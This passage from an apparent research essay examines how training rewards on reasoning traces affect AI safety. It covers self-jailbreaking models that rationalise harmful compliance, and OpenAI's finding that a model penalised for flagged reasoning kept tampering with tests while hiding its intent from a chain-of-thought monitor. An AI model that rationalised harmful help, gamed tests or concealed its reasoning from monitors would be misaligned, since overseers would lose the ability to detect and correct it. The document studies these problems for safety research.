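Training on the 700 examples produced most of the improvement. But Cao and colleagues needed only 500 examples to teach a model to check its answers, so 700 examples chosen at random might have worked nearly as well.

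AW-DPO was designed for this failure, in which a harmful answer follows sound reasoning. The failure happens at the closing tag, where AW-DPO splits the response, so putting the weight on the answer targets the part that goes wrong.

A weaker connection between the reasoning trace and the answer can also be helpful. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found attention heads that shift attention away from the reasoning tokens, which reduces the influence of a rationalisation and allows the model to refuse. Some refusals may therefore depend on the model attending less to its own reasoning.

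### Reasoning that ends in compliance

Sometimes the reasoning itself leads a model to give a harmful answer. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied models that developers had trained further on harmless mathematics, science or programming problems. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT's prompts, and the reasoning versions to between 60% and 95%, even though the requests were not disguised. In many cases, the model's reasoning supplied a justification that led it to help. Asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model assumed that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this.

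When asked directly, the models still classified 95% to 99% of the prompts as unsafe. In over 85% of these cases, the trace identified the harm and then gave reasons to discount it. Such reasoning preceded roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so it explains a large part of the problem but not all.

To test cause and effect, Yong and Bach stopped the model at a sentence that explained away the harm and regenerated that sentence until it no longer did so. They then compared how the original and the replacement changed the model's internal state along two directions, one associated with compliance and the other with perceiving harm.

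| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Regenerated sentence without an excuse | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Everything before the sentence was identical, so the excuse must have caused the shift. The table doesn't show how often the final answer changed. But pushing the internal state back towards perceiving harm after an excuse made the model refuse more often, which links the shift to the answer.

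These failures begin in the reasoning, so they support scoring it, though not particularly in the way AW-DPO does. A trace that identifies a request as illegal but then assumes, without evidence, that the user is innocent may contain no harmful instructions, so a judge looking for harmful content could give it a low harmfulness score.

Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data, which raised the refusal rate above 95% without reducing reasoning ability. Yet about 37% of the retrained model's safe answers followed a reasoning trace that contained an excuse for complying. The training seems to have made the model less compliant in general, so that it refused despite its own bad argument. Hu and colleagues would count at least some of these responses as mismatches between faulty reasoning and a safe answer, while a developer who cares only about the answer would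 have nothing to fix.

### The case for rewarding the text

One of the two main reasons to fix such traces anyway is that a trace can itself leak harmful instructions. Hiding the trace doesn't help once the company has released the model's weights, because anyone who runs the model can read everything it writes. All the models Hu and colleagues trained were open-weight, which makes their decision to count harm in the trace easier to defend.

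The other reason to reward the reasoning separately is that a model with faulty reasoning may comply with the next request. This depends on whether the reasoning produces the refusal. If it doesn't, correcting the reasoning won't make the next answer safer. If it does, rewarding good answers should already favour the reasoning that leads to them, so a separate reward is less necessary.

A reasoning reward should be most useful when the reasoning influences the answer but can't be judged well from the answers alone. This happens when every sampled answer to a prompt is harmful, or when several refusals rest on arguments of very different quality. RAPO's ablation is some evidence that such a reward helps, though its reward didn't depend on whether the reasoning's assessment was correct.

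### The case against

A model can earn a reward for harmless-looking reasoning by reasoning better or by leaving out whatever looks bad. If it leaves things out, the trace becomes less useful for finding out what the model is doing.

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that required it to make tests pass. The model sometimes cheated by tampering with the tests, and its reasoning trace often included the plan to do so. GPT-4o, used as a monitor, caught far more cheating when given the trace as well as the model's actions.

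OpenAI then lowered the model's reward whenever a monitor flagged its reasoning. The model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly. But it still cheated, and the monitor now missed almost all of it because the reasoning no longer revealed the model's intention to cheat. The monitor read only the reasoning, and one that also examined the code changes would have caught some of the cheating.

A monitor can become less useful even if the model never learns to conceal anything. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times and its reasoning reveals the misbehaviour in 90 cases. If training against the monitor eliminates 80 of those 90 and none of the other ten, misbehaviour falls by 80%, but the monitor now catches only half of what remains, down from 90%.

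OpenAI recommends that developers not apply strong optimisation pressure to the reasoning of their most advanced models. It argues that reading the reasoning may be one of the few ways to supervise systems more capable than people, and that developers would struggle to notice when a model began to hide its intentions. It accepts that light pressure can improve both ability and behaviour, but urges extreme caution even then. It suggests using a separate model to summarise or clean up the reasoning, so that users don't see unpleasant content.

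Deliberative alignment follows the same principle in its reinforcement learning stage, which doesn't reward the reasoning text. But its first stage does shape the reasoning, by fine-tuning the model on filtered traces. People can inspect those traces before the model learns to imitate them. Rewarding the reasoning during reinforcement learning would strengthen whatever text scores well, including text that nobody anticipated.

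DPO falls between the two. It uses a fixed set of responses, so the model can't keep searching for new ways to score well with the judge, but it still learns to avoid whatever the judge scored low. AW-DPO's small learning rate and short training also limit the pressure. When both traces in a pair are equally harmless, AW-DPO puts less pressure on the reasoning than standard DPO does. But it pushes hardest against traces that openly reveal the harm, which a monitor would catch most easily. The judge's low reliability on reasoning adds to the risk that the model learns to get high scores instead of assessing requests better.

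It is unclear how far OpenAI's result applies to refusals. When someone asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions, the harm is in the answer, which a monitor can read. The reasoning trace matters more when a model works through a long task and its actions are hard to check. Little may be lost if training on refusals affects only how the model reasons about refusals, but the loss could be serious if it teaches the model to make all its reasoning look harmless. Hu and colleagues didn't test for this wider effect.

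### Training on the answer alone

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to stop training from obscuring it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that a model can stop revealing unwanted behaviour in its trace even when the penalty depends only on the answer, and identifies two ways this happens.

A model trained to write safe-looking answers may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. The same parameters produce both, so a change in one easily affects the other.

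The second follows from how reinforcement learning assigns credit. If the reward $R$ depends only on the answer $a$, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(a)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, c)\big)\Big]$$

The first term inside the brackets makes a trace $c$ more likely when a highly rated answer follows it. Safe-looking traces tend to lead to safe-looking answers, so training reinforces them even though no judge reads them. Apart from TARS's format check, TARS and RECAP reward only the answer, and both give the tokens of the model's own reasoning the same credit as the answer. Both routes therefore remain possible.

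The paper proposes a remedy for each. To prevent the first effect, one model writes the reasoning and another writes the answer. To prevent the second, the penalty on the answer no longer counts towards the trace. If $T$ is the reward for completing the task and $P$ the penalty for an unwanted feature of the answer, the update becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[T\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + (T - P)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, c)\Big]$$

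Like AW-DPO, this method gives the reasoning and the answer different credit, but it does so to keep optimisation pressure off the reasoning, whereas AW-DPO does so to correct it. In two of the three test settings, the remedies produced more informative traces with similar or better task performance. In the third, they clearly reduced task performance.

An earlier version of this work, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025), tested a single task. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented that the model could learn narrow habits for that task, and that the unwanted behaviour probably needed little or no reasoning. The later paper's additional tasks partly answer the first point. The second remains important, because a model can more easily leave something out of its trace if it can succeed without writing it down.

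Refusals may well depend little on the reasoning that precedes them. If AW-DPO's models refuse almost as reliably without a reasoning trace, the trace can easily change while the answers stay the same. The weaker the link between reasoning and refusal, the less a developer gains from rewarding the reasoning and the more easily the reward can distort it.

AW-DPO could also avoid direct pressure on the reasoning. Setting the reasoning weight to zero and the answer weight to one for every pair, and leaving out the scaling factor, gives the loss

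$$-\log \sigma(\beta m_a)$$

which contains no term for the probability of the trace. This closes the second route but not the first, because the same parameters still write both segments. It would also keep the part of AW-DPO that corrects a harmful answer after sound reasoning, the failure with the best support from studies of models' internal states. The drawback is that this loss teaches the model to prefer the safe answer whatever the trace says, which could make refusals depend even less on reasoning.

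### What laboratories do

OpenAI still relies on readable reasoning, which Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* as an important part of its safety strategy because it lets the company oversee how a model reasons and catch misbehaviour. They released much of the test suite that OpenAI uses to measure how much a reasoning trace reveals. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone, but adds that changes in training methods, data or scale might undermine it.

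Keeping the reasoning out of the reward has proved difficult. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's admission that the models grading some of its recent training runs could read the reasoning. According to the review, Anthropic also graded reasoning by accident while training Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake hadn't made its models' reasoning less informative, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis, so some exposure may do little harm. But a grader that deliberately scores the reasoning, as RAPO's and AW-DPO's judges do, applies much stronger pressure than one that can merely read it.

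When OpenAI asked several advanced models to control what they wrote in their reasoning, they did surprisingly badly. This offered some reassurance because it suggested that they might also be unable to disguise their reasoning from a monitor. Larger models had somewhat more control, while further post-training and longer reasoning reduced it.

However, OpenAI more recently reported in its system card for Astra that the model's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models did. The decline has no single established cause, so it isn't evidence that rewarding the reasoning was to blame. But it gives developers more reason to be cautious about any training method that might make reasoning even less informative. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report by the British government's AI Security Institute based on 25 expert interviews, explains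 why the harm would extend beyond monitoring during use. Developers and regulators also need oversight to audit models before release and to investigate incidents afterwards.
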